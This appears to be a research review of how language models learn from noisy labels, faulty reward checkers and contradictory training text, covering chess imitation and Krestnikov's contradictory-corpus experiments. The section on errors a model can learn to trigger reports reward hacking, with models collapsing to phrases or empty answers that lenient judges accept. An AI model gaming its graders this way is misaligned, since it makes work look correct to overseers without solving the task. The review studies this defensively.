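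| Task and student | Teacher | Student, unfiltered labels | Student, trusted labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Training on trusted labels often matched training on correct ones. On the first two tasks, however, training on unfiltered labels already came within one and a half points of training on correct ones, so filtering could add little. The OLMo2 results show that filtering can also leave a wide gap.

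The chess student that outperformed one trained on correct labels did so mainly because of the puzzles selected for its training. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves.

The method needs some correct labels. The questions used to train the small network can come from a different dataset, but they need the same format. A network trained on multiple-choice questions, for instance, is less reliable when judging answers in another format. If the supposedly correct labels share the teacher's systematic errors, the network will learn to treat those errors as correct.

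### Automatic checkers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the model's code on tests. The program gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

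Checkers can reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the key contains "1/2", or accept a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes. Checkers that compare answers using fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while those that use a language model as a judge mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Some judges have approved a response that consisted only of a colon.

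### Random reward errors

Random reward errors weaken the training signal in much the same way as random label errors. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

If the checker gives the opposite reward 40% of the time, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2. When the error rate is the same for correct and wrong answers, $J$ equals the factor $1-2\tau$ in Angluin and Laird's formula, so learning slows as the error rate approaches 50%, as it does with noisy labels.

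Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. It scored 4.8% before training, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

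Other models are less robust. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although $J$ was still 0.4. In a different study, which used a fixed amount of training and lacked some common safeguards, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The formula therefore describes the average direction of learning but doesn't guarantee that a particular model will reach the same final accuracy.

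False positives and false negatives can also reduce a model's accuracy by different amounts at the same value of $J$. In one test on programming problems, a model trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8%. At $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A grader's mistakes are much more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger them. In ordinary training on labels, the data are fixed, so the share of wrong labels stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores answers that the model writes, and training changes those answers, so the share of wrong grades can rise.

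Suppose a checker wrongly accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and the model uses the phrase in one answer in a thousand. A test of the checker would show almost no errors from this flaw. But every answer with the phrase earns a reward, so training makes the phrase more common, and the checker's error rate rises. Eventually the model may use the phrase in every answer and stop solving the problems.

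Gupta and Joshi report a controlled test of this kind on arithmetic problems by Egashira and colleagues. A model trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger offered too little advantage over the model's other answers.

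Models also learn to exploit grading flaws that nobody introduced deliberately. In one study with a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers. Wrongly rejecting answers can also change a model's behaviour. When one checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

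A predictable mistake does less damage if the model can't use it to earn more reward. When a set of programming tests was too lenient, the average training reward rose by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate, stricter tests barely changed. The mistakes didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

Fixing known triggers helps but may not be enough. In one study, retraining a judge on the outputs that fooled it kept all eight earlier collapses from recurring, but a new search found other outputs that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time. In the arithmetic test, using an accurate checker at every tenth step turned some permanent losses into delays, but preventing a complete collapse required using it at every second step.

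### Why studies disagree about noisy rewards

The results with reversed rewards seem to conflict with Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The paper re-examined an earlier claim that a model trained only on wrong answer keys does almost as well as one trained on correct keys. The wrong keys were mistakes that the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had made itself. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the examples were unsuitable, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had rejected a correct answer written in a different form.

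With these examples removed, a model trained on wrong answer keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of error. Randomly reversed rewards don't favour any particular mistake, and the questions with accurate rewards outweigh them. But wrong keys taken from the model's own answers reward the mistakes it already tends to make. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, because it could match them without learning anything new.

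The noise rates in the two experiments also measure different things. Reversing the reward for a question rewards every wrong answer, while a wrong key rewards only one. With half the rewards reversed, $J$ is zero and a model learns nothing, but with half the keys wrong, models trained with the methods Zhu and Kang tested scored only 3 to 7 points below models trained on correct keys, because the other half still rewarded correct answers. On MATH-500, this loss was similar to the 3.8-point loss that Lv and colleagues found with 40% of rewards reversed. The two groups therefore report similar losses at moderate noise rates but disagree about whether to call them small.

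The results differ most when every answer key is wrong, because correct answers then earn no reward. Keys made of random numbers were even worse than keys made from the model's own mistakes, and left the model less accurate than before training. A correction similar to the forward correction for noisy labels didn't help with the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true noise rate. The correction assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the question.

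Improvement on MATH-500 is also weak evidence that a model has learned from its rewards. In one study, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, but random rewards did little for models from other families or made them worse. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of them. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the apparent tolerance of random errors may not apply equally to other models.

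Zhu and Kang also studied errors made by people. They checked 600 training examples for a task in which models turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five larger models were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

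## Can a model that imitates many people outperform each of them?

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform each of them if it gives their most common answer instead of reproducing their range of answers. This works when different people make different mistakes. A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know, and it can sometimes combine facts when no single person knows all of them.

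### Why exact imitation is not enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word in their title for cases where a model trained to imitate several sources scores higher than the best of them. In their basic setting, one of $k$ sources, picked at random, answers each training question. With unlimited data, a model that minimises the cross-entropy loss learns the average of the sources' answer probabilities. If it draws its answers at random from that average, its expected score $R$ is the average of the sources' scores:

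$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{source } i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{source } i)$$

An average can't be higher than its highest member, so exact imitation never beats the best source in this setting.

Lowering the temperature can change the result. At temperature $t$, a language model typically raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $t=1$ the probabilities are unchanged. As $t$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, so the model gives the answer its sources would give most often, as if they had voted.

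Suppose three experts each answer the same ten questions. The first gets two wrong, the second three and the third four, so they score 80%, 70% and 60%. If no two experts miss the same question, the right answer always gets at least two of the three votes. But if the third expert shares all three of the second's wrong answers, and the first expert's mistakes are still on other questions, the wrong answer wins the vote on three questions.

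| Temperature | Accuracy if all mistakes are on different questions | Accuracy if two experts share three mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 70% |
| 0 | 100% | 70% |

At temperature 1, the model scores 70%, the experts' average, whether their mistakes are on the same questions or different ones. At lower temperatures, it outperforms the best expert only if the mistakes are on different questions. When the mistakes are shared, lowering the temperature makes the model more reliable on three questions and less reliable on three others by the same amount. It makes no difference on the remaining four, which all the experts answer correctly.

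Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at some sufficiently low temperature beats its best source if and only if always choosing the model's most probable answer would. One source can be enough, if it gives the best answer most of the time and a random one otherwise. With several sources, the best answer doesn't have to be the one any of them gives most often. If one player chooses the best move 45% of the time and a particular blunder 55% of the time, and another does the same with a different blunder, their average gives the best move 45% of the time and each blunder 27.5%.

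### The chess experiment

Chess ratings make it easy to compare a model with the people it imitates. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained models on those between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated the models by having them play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program.

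At a temperature of 0.001, two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, both reached ratings of around 1500. They exceeded the highest rating in their training data only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played about as well as those players, but no better.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to judge the 1000-cap model's moves in positions from 100 games.

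| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improved the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think the model mainly avoids occasional blunders at critical moments. Small improvements can also add up, since the model made about 38 moves per game. But it chose Stockfish's best move less than a third of the time, so lowering the temperature did not remove the weaknesses that most of these players share.

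They attribute the failure at 1500 to stronger players making less diverse choices. In their account, a player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes such mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating caps. This is only modest support, because such positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and players can vary their moves without making mistakes.

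Another possibility is that a small model playing without a board can't reach a rating much above 1500, whatever games it learns from. All three models ended up near that level, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Maia, an earlier family of networks that imitate human players, produced similar results, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to these models. Zhang and Malach (2024) report in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same research, that a version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500. The chess site Lichess announced Maia in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, which compares playing this version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

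The advantage seems to shrink for stronger players here too. In a blog post, a Lichess user used chess puzzles to test versions trained to imitate players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900, and their performance ratings were 1336, 1362 and 1363. In ordinary play, the weakest and strongest versions were also rated within 200 points of each other. If the weakest plays at about 1500, the strongest plays at no more than about 1700, which is below the 1900-rated players it imitates. This conflicts with the announcement's claim that every version plays above its training level.

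### What the vote counts

The theory assumes that every source could answer every question, but after about move 15 almost every chess position is new. The model therefore has to combine moves from similar positions, as an image classifier combines the labels of similar pictures. If it treats two positions as similar when they require different moves, the vote can favor the wrong move even though the players' mistakes are independent.

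A low temperature also acts on one piece of text at a time, not on whole answers. Suppose 40% of players would move the queen to d4, written "Qd4", while 30% would play the knight move "Nf3" and another 30% the knight move "Nc3". Qd4 is the most popular move, but 60% of the moves begin with "N", so a model that writes the most probable character at each step will move a knight. The same can happen in ordinary language when people word the right answer in several ways but a wrong answer in only one.

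Zhang and colleagues also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures gave better answers. This shows that sampling adds errors, but it isn't evidence of transcendence, because they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### Simulated experts with independent errors

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with written facts and simulated experts whose knowledge they could control. They took a network of about 54,500 real facts connecting 25,000 people, places and other entities, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could already know the answers. A typical training sentence is "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

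Each simulated expert has a personal version of the network in which some facts are wrong. The researchers made each wrong fact by replacing one of its two entities with another of the same type, such as one place with another. They then generated paragraphs about entities from each expert's version of the facts, trained the language model GPT-2 on these paragraphs, and tested whether it completed sentences with the true answer.

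In the first experiment, called skill denoising, every expert writes about all subjects and makes independent errors. Trained on text from 100 experts who each know 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

As with noisy labels, the right answer only has to be the most common one. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 give wrong answers scattered over many entities. With only a few experts, the right answer would often be no more common than a wrong one.

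Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that independent errors are unrealistic, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it. A vote would then favour the misconception, so the researchers also studied other ways a model could outperform its sources.

### When people write about what they know

A model can benefit from expertise without being told who the experts are, if experts write most of the text on their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If they write equal amounts about both subjects, a model that imitates them exactly also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model's accuracy on legal questions is

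$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

and the same on medical ones. It outperforms both people even at temperature 1. If each instead wrote only 20% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 42%, which is worse than either.

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_a(x)-r_b(x)\big)\big(g_a(x)-g_b(x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

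where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$, $g_a(x)$ is the probability that text about $x$ comes from $a$, and the average is over the test questions. On average, the expert who knows more about a question must write more about it. In the example, the product is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for both subjects.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is better at every subject and writes more about every subject, the average is positive, but exact imitation still can't beat that expert. The proof also assumes that the model reproduces the mixture of answers exactly. It doesn't do so at temperature zero, where voting can produce a gain even when both experts write equally about everything.

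To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the facts overall, with different strengths in different groups. When an expert wrote about an entity, the chance of including each fact was

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

where $s$ is the expert's accuracy in that group of facts and $\alpha$ controls how closely experts keep to what they know. With enough experts and a high $\alpha$, the model became almost perfectly accurate at both levels of knowledge. Accuracy rose steadily as they increased $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1.

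Even the lowest setting in this test, $\alpha = 0.8$, is favourable, because an expert is five times as likely to include a fact from a fully known group as one from a completely unknown group. The wrong facts are also random substitutions made separately for each expert, so the experiment doesn't include the shared misconceptions that motivated it, and part of the gain may come from voting.

Shared misconceptions would make selection much harder. Suppose everyone who doesn't know a fact believes the same falsehood, and people who know the truth are five times as likely to write about it. The truth then appears more often than the falsehood only if more than one person in six knows it. If one person in a hundred knows it, those who do must write about it more than 99 times as often as everyone else.

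Experts are often more likely than other people to write about their subject. Few people without medical training write about rare diseases, for instance. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes this mechanism and suggests exceptions, such as conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most may be the least informed. Most text about the personality traits of Virgos comes from people who believe in astrology. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about these traits in 2023, it listed them as if they were facts.

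### Combining facts that no single person knows

Voting and selection can make a model better overall than any one person, but they only choose among answers that people already give. Cunningham points out that a model could also combine what different people know. In a simplified version of the argument, one person knows that soup, bread and coffee cost £8 together and that the meal costs £6 without bread. Another knows the same total and that the meal costs £7 without coffee. Neither can work out the price of the soup, but someone with both sets of facts can work out that bread costs £2 and coffee £1, so the soup costs £5.

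Abreu and colleagues tested this ability, which they call skill generalisation, with questions that require two facts. For example, a model could work out who governs the place where Glimmerhold died from the facts that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. No single expert knew both facts needed for a test question. The experts' statements were all true, so the experiment tested only the ability to combine facts.

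The researchers trained the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on the individual facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 examples of two-fact answers in which one expert knew both facts.

| Method | Accuracy on facts from different experts |
|---|---|
| Guessing a common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-fact examples | 34% |
| The same, with the individual facts reworded in several ways | 37% |
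| Writing down the intermediate fact before answering | Over 60% |

The models had learned nearly all the individual facts, so most of their failures came from not combining them. More two-fact examples steadily improved the results, but rewording those examples didn't help.

Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model learns to combine facts when this is simpler than memorising every combination. In their simplified theory, memorising takes one stored entry for each two-fact example, while combining takes one for each fact plus a fixed amount. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, combining should be simpler unless the fixed amount is large. But accuracy without an intermediate step was only 34%, so a preference for simple solutions is not enough to make a model combine facts reliably.

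Writing down the intermediate fact helps because it splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert can answer. The model then only needs to recall the right expert's answer at each step. With real text, though, a common misconception about the intermediate fact could lead it to the wrong final answer.

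## What does a language model learn from a corpus that contradicts itself?

A language model trained on contradictory answers mostly learns how often each answer occurs. In experiments with mathematics problems, models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than its frequency in the training text when the wrong answers varied at random, but not when they followed one false rule. A model's most probable answer can still be right when half of its training text is wrong, because varied wrong answers each get only a small share of the probability.

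The main evidence comes from Krestnikov, who trained models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on contradictory solutions. Krestnikov first concluded that models favour whichever answers are easier to compress. In a revised version, Krestnikov found that the original measure had greatly exaggerated the preference for correct answers, and withdrew several claims.

### Problems with two answers

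The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format, so neither frequency nor a more formal style can explain a preference for the correct solutions.

For example, one problem is to simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$, and the correct answer is $2x+15$. A random error changes one step, so the solution might end with $2x+11$. A coherent error applies the same false rule to every problem of its type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in the brackets, so $3(2x+5)$ becomes $6x+5$ and the final answer is $2x+5$. A model that has learned this rule can predict the wrong answer to a new problem, but nothing in the problem indicates which random error will appear.

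### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

The first version of the study showed a model the correct solution and one wrong solution, and counted how often the correct one got the higher probability. When the errors are random, a model with no preference would not score 50% on this test.

Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the corpus are correct, and the rest are split equally among eight different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.0625. The correct solution is eight times as probable as any one error, so the model scores 100% when the two are compared, even though it gives the errors a total probability of 0.5. If the errors instead follow a coherent rule, there is only one wrong solution, and it ties with the correct one at 0.5.

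The revised version compares the correct solution with every error that the program generating the problems could have made:

$$\text{correct share} = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum_i p(\text{error}_i)}$$

In the example, this is $0.5/(0.5 + 8 \times 0.0625)$, or 50%. A model that matches frequencies therefore scores 50% with either kind of error, and a higher score means it favours the correct solution.

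| Size of model | Wrong solutions | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million parameters | Random errors | 59.0% |
| 86 million parameters | One coherent rule | 48.8% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | Random errors | about 55% to 57% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | One coherent rule | about 50% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | Varied errors that the model can learn to predict | about 43% to 45% |

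With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models scored 87.4% on the one-against-one test, 37 points above chance. Their correct share was only 9 points above chance, so most of the apparent preference for correct answers came from the wrong answers being split among different errors.

An exploratory test in an earlier version also shows that the one-against-one test can be misleading. Models trained only on wrong solutions, two for each problem, still gave the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one in 54% to 60% of pairs. These models could not have learned from the corpus which solutions were correct, but correct solutions may have simpler numbers or other features that make them easier to predict.

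The correct share can be biased too, because a weak model gives some probability to many plausible wrong solutions regardless of its training text, and each one lowers the score. In the models with 3.5 million parameters, the correct share was 53 points below the one-against-one score and far below 50%. Krestnikov therefore considers the preference established at 86 million parameters but not in smaller models. The same bias could make 59.0% an underestimate. The figure could also be an overestimate, because the measure doesn't count wrong solutions that the program never produces, and a model that hasn't learned exactly which errors are possible may give some probability to those.

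Models with 1.12 billion parameters or more were trained on less than half of their corpus, and the measure also depends on a model's architecture, so the lower figures for the larger models don't show that the preference shrinks with size.

The false rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them easier to predict, so the 48.8% for the coherent rule doesn't show a real preference for falsehood either. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3% in the main corpus, and between 49.3% and 49.9% in a corpus where each problem appeared only once.

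### When most of the solutions are wrong

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with two or four random errors for each correct solution.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency matching | Measured correct share | Measured share, solutions of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

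The figure in the first row is lower than the 59.0% above because this test included some problems that the main analysis left out. In each corpus, the models gave the correct solution more probability than its frequency, and the excess didn't shrink as errors became more common. This is the study's best evidence that the models do more than match frequencies, although it comes from only two training runs per corpus. But when four in five solutions were wrong, the models still gave most of the probability to wrong ones.

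### When the model can predict which error will appear

Random errors are both varied and unpredictable. To separate these properties, Krestnikov built a corpus whose errors were varied but predictable from the problem. The correct share then fell from about 55–57% to about 43–45%, so variety alone doesn't give the correct answer an advantage. This agrees with the experiments on photographs, in which networks reproduced errors to the extent that they could predict them from the picture.

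These models still favored the correct answer over the predictable error in a direct comparison. Both results can be true if a model gives some probability to errors that belong to other problems. For example, it might give 0.44 to the correct solution, 0.40 to the error that actually appears with the problem and 0.16 to errors from other problems. The cause of the low share is unresolved. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the corpora with predictable and unpredictable errors differed in other ways.

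### Why the most probable answer can still be right

Wrong answers are split among different errors, which makes the one-against-one test misleading but helps a model that always gives its most probable answer. In the example with eight possible errors, a model that only matched the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution every time at temperature zero, but only half the time if it sampled its answers.

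This is an inference from how the probabilities divide, not a finding of the study. Rolnick and colleagues observed the same plurality condition in image classifiers. When the errors follow a coherent rule, the correct answer loses this advantage because all the wrong answers to a problem are the same.

The models' own written solutions are consistent with this. Each model solved 500 problems at temperature zero, and an algebra program checked the results.

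| Parameters | Correct after training with random errors | Correct after training with a coherent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.6% |

These totals include multi-step arithmetic, which the 86-million-parameter models never got right because it requires carrying digits accurately through long calculations. On the other three types of problem, the models trained with random errors averaged about 70% accuracy, although only half of their training solutions were correct. Those trained with errors that followed a coherent rule averaged about 47%, close to the 50% expected if the correct and incorrect answers were equally likely. The gap was largest in factoring, at 70.4% against 38.3%.

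The smaller models' written solutions also differed with the kind of training, although the correct share could not distinguish the two kinds. But a model that only matched frequencies would show a similar gap, so these results aren't evidence of an additional preference for the truth.

### When the false rule is more common

A model usually favours a coherent falsehood that is more common than the truth. In a test of a model with 3.5 million parameters, each problem appeared only once, with either a correct solution or one based on the false rule. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one is fair because each problem has only one possible wrong solution.

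| Solutions that follow the false rule | Problems on which the model favours the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A modest majority of false solutions was therefore enough to make the model prefer the false answer on most problems. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would prefer the false solution on every problem once its share passed 50%. The gradual rise suggests that small models estimate the frequencies imperfectly and that their estimates vary from problem to problem.

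With random errors, the correct solution still won 59.9% of comparisons when 90% of the solutions were wrong. This doesn't show that the model favours the truth, because each individual error may be hardly more common than the correct solution. If a problem has about eight possible errors, each accounts for about 11% of the solutions, against 10% for the correct one. The first version of the study reported 67% and treated it as evidence that a preference for truth can outweigh frequency.

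### The compression explanation

Krestnikov's original explanation relied on the link between prediction and compression. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts a corpus well can also compress it well. A few rules are enough to generate all the correct solutions, but random errors have to be recorded one at a time, and picking one of eight equally likely errors takes three bits. A coherent false rule, like a true one, has to be recorded only once, however many problems it covers. Krestnikov hypothesised that training favours the set of answers with the shorter description, and so favours the correct answers only when the errors have no common structure.

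A program that compresses the corpus has to encode the wrong solutions as well as the correct ones, and does so most efficiently by assigning each a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. A small model might favour the correct solutions because it fails to learn the random errors well, but the link between prediction and compression doesn't imply such a preference.

The most direct test used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Every rule was short, but recording which of $N$ rules applied to each problem would take another $\log_2 N$ bits per problem. The hypothesis therefore predicted that adding a second rule would restore the preference for correct answers. On the one-against-one test, it seemed to:

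| Number of false rules | One-against-one score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 82.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% |
| 10 | 88.3% |

The first version presented this jump as strong evidence for the compression explanation. But with two false rules, a model that matches frequencies assigns probability 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.25 to each false one, so the correct answer has the higher probability in every comparison even if the compression explanation is wrong. The revised version treats the experiment as a negative control and withdraws the claim that it supports the explanation.

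Tests based on description length also failed to support it. The first version compressed correct and wrong solutions with gzip, a file-compression program, and found that the one-against-one score tended to be higher when the wrong solutions compressed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across nine conditions. However, the six conditions with random errors or several false rules all scored above 50%, and the other three scored below. Splitting could produce this pattern whether or not compression matters.

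As an exception to the main result, the models disfavoured one of the corruptions that followed a single rule, so they don't always treat a consistent false answer the same as the truth. Some consistent rules may be harder for a network to learn. Compression may explain the small preference that remained under the new measure, especially since that preference disappeared when the errors became predictable, but the experiments don't establish it as the cause.

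### Swapping names in Wikipedia

A second set of experiments used 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, with the original names in half of the training text and swapped names in the other half. Random swaps replaced each name with an arbitrary name of the same type, such as one country with another. Coherent swaps used the same replacements throughout, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo".

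The models favoured the original paragraph in 70% to 72% of comparisons when the swaps were random and in 46% to 49% when they were coherent. The first version concluded that the mathematics results also held for natural text. But there are so many possible random swaps that a model that matched frequencies would score close to 100%, so a score of 70% doesn't show a preference for the original names.

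The correct share didn't solve the problem for paragraphs with a single swapped name, where Krestnikov compared the original name with an average of 2,764 alternatives. Models trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored close to 100%, but they scored between 1.7% and 5.6%. This happened because the small probabilities of so many alternatives added up to far more than the probability of the right name. So the random half of the experiment gives no evidence about whether the models prefer true statements.

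The coherent half is easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one altered version. The models showed no preference for the original names on the one-against-one test. Their correct share averaged 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from frequency matching, but this figure comes from only 25 paragraphs.

### Adding evidence against a false rule

A corpus might also contain evidence that a coherent answer is wrong. In one experiment, each solution ended with a check, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. The check left no remainder when the solution was correct, but when the solution used the false rule, it left a remainder that varied from problem to problem.

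With these checks, models with 3.5 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons, against 47.2% in the ordinary coherent corpus. Without the checks, the figure for the same problems was 44.3%, so the improvement came from the checks. But an unpredictable remainder also splits the wrong solution's probability among many possible numbers. Since the study didn't measure the correct share here, we can't tell how much of the improvement reflects a real preference for the correct solution.

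The improvement was smaller in larger models, with a score of 60.5% at 86 million parameters. The first version suggested that larger models might be better at learning coherent errors and so benefit less from checks. The revised version drops this explanation because the one-against-one test exaggerates less as models grow, which could produce the same decline.

Evidence against a false rule seems to help less when it is predictable. An earlier version of the study added observations showing that the false rule's predictions didn't match reality, but the models still favoured the correct solution in only about 49% of comparisons. The discrepancies followed a regular pattern, so a model could learn them along with the false rule.

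### How far the results extend

The largest model in the study is small by current standards. The controlled results all come from formal mathematics, where each problem has one correct answer and the program can list the possible errors. Another experiment mixed contradictory mathematics into ordinary web text, but it used only the one-against-one test, so the revised version reports it as descriptive.

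Besides being more predictable than the ordinary random errors, the coherent false rules changed about three steps per solution instead of one. When Krestnikov spread random errors over the same number of steps, the models favoured the correct solution in 74.5% of comparisons, still far above the 47.2% for the coherent rule. The number of changed steps is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although splitting affects this comparison too.

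One author did the whole study and released the code and the results of individual training runs. The closest independent evidence comes from related experiments, not replications.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) trained small language models to add, first on correct sums with up to 10 digits, then on their own answers to progressively longer sums. In a further test, researchers trained them on 19-digit sums and replaced some of the answers with random numbers of the same length. The models still performed well with up to 80% of the answers replaced. Training on a model's own mistakes hurt performance more than training on random errors at a similar level of accuracy. This supports the contrast between random and patterned errors without a one-against-one test, although a model's own mistakes need not follow a single false rule.

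In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) studied what networks learn internally from random errors. They trained two-layer networks on addition in which totals wrap around to zero after 112, much as hours wrap around on a clock. Each problem had only one label, and up to 80% of the labels were wrong. The networks memorised the wrong labels, and at high noise rates they did poorly on new problems.

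Yet the networks had also learned the correct rule. On clean data, networks solve this task by representing numbers as repeating waves. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit, which raised accuracy on new problems to nearly 100% even for networks trained with 80% wrong labels. But the method depends on knowing the form of the solution. A false rule such as "add the numbers, then add one" has the same wave structure, so the method would probably recover that rule just as well if the labels followed it.

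These networks also began fitting the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones, the reverse of the order others had reported for image classifiers. Liu and Lu also found that networks began fitting wrong labels first on handwritten digits when every training step used the whole dataset. Their result may not apply to most training, which uses small batches, but it is a reason not to assume that networks always learn correct labels first.

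A rival explanation is that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on data structured this way. Recognising whether the earlier statements were true helped the model predict the later ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then gradually learned an internal distinction between true and false. Experiments with pretrained language models supported the same pattern.

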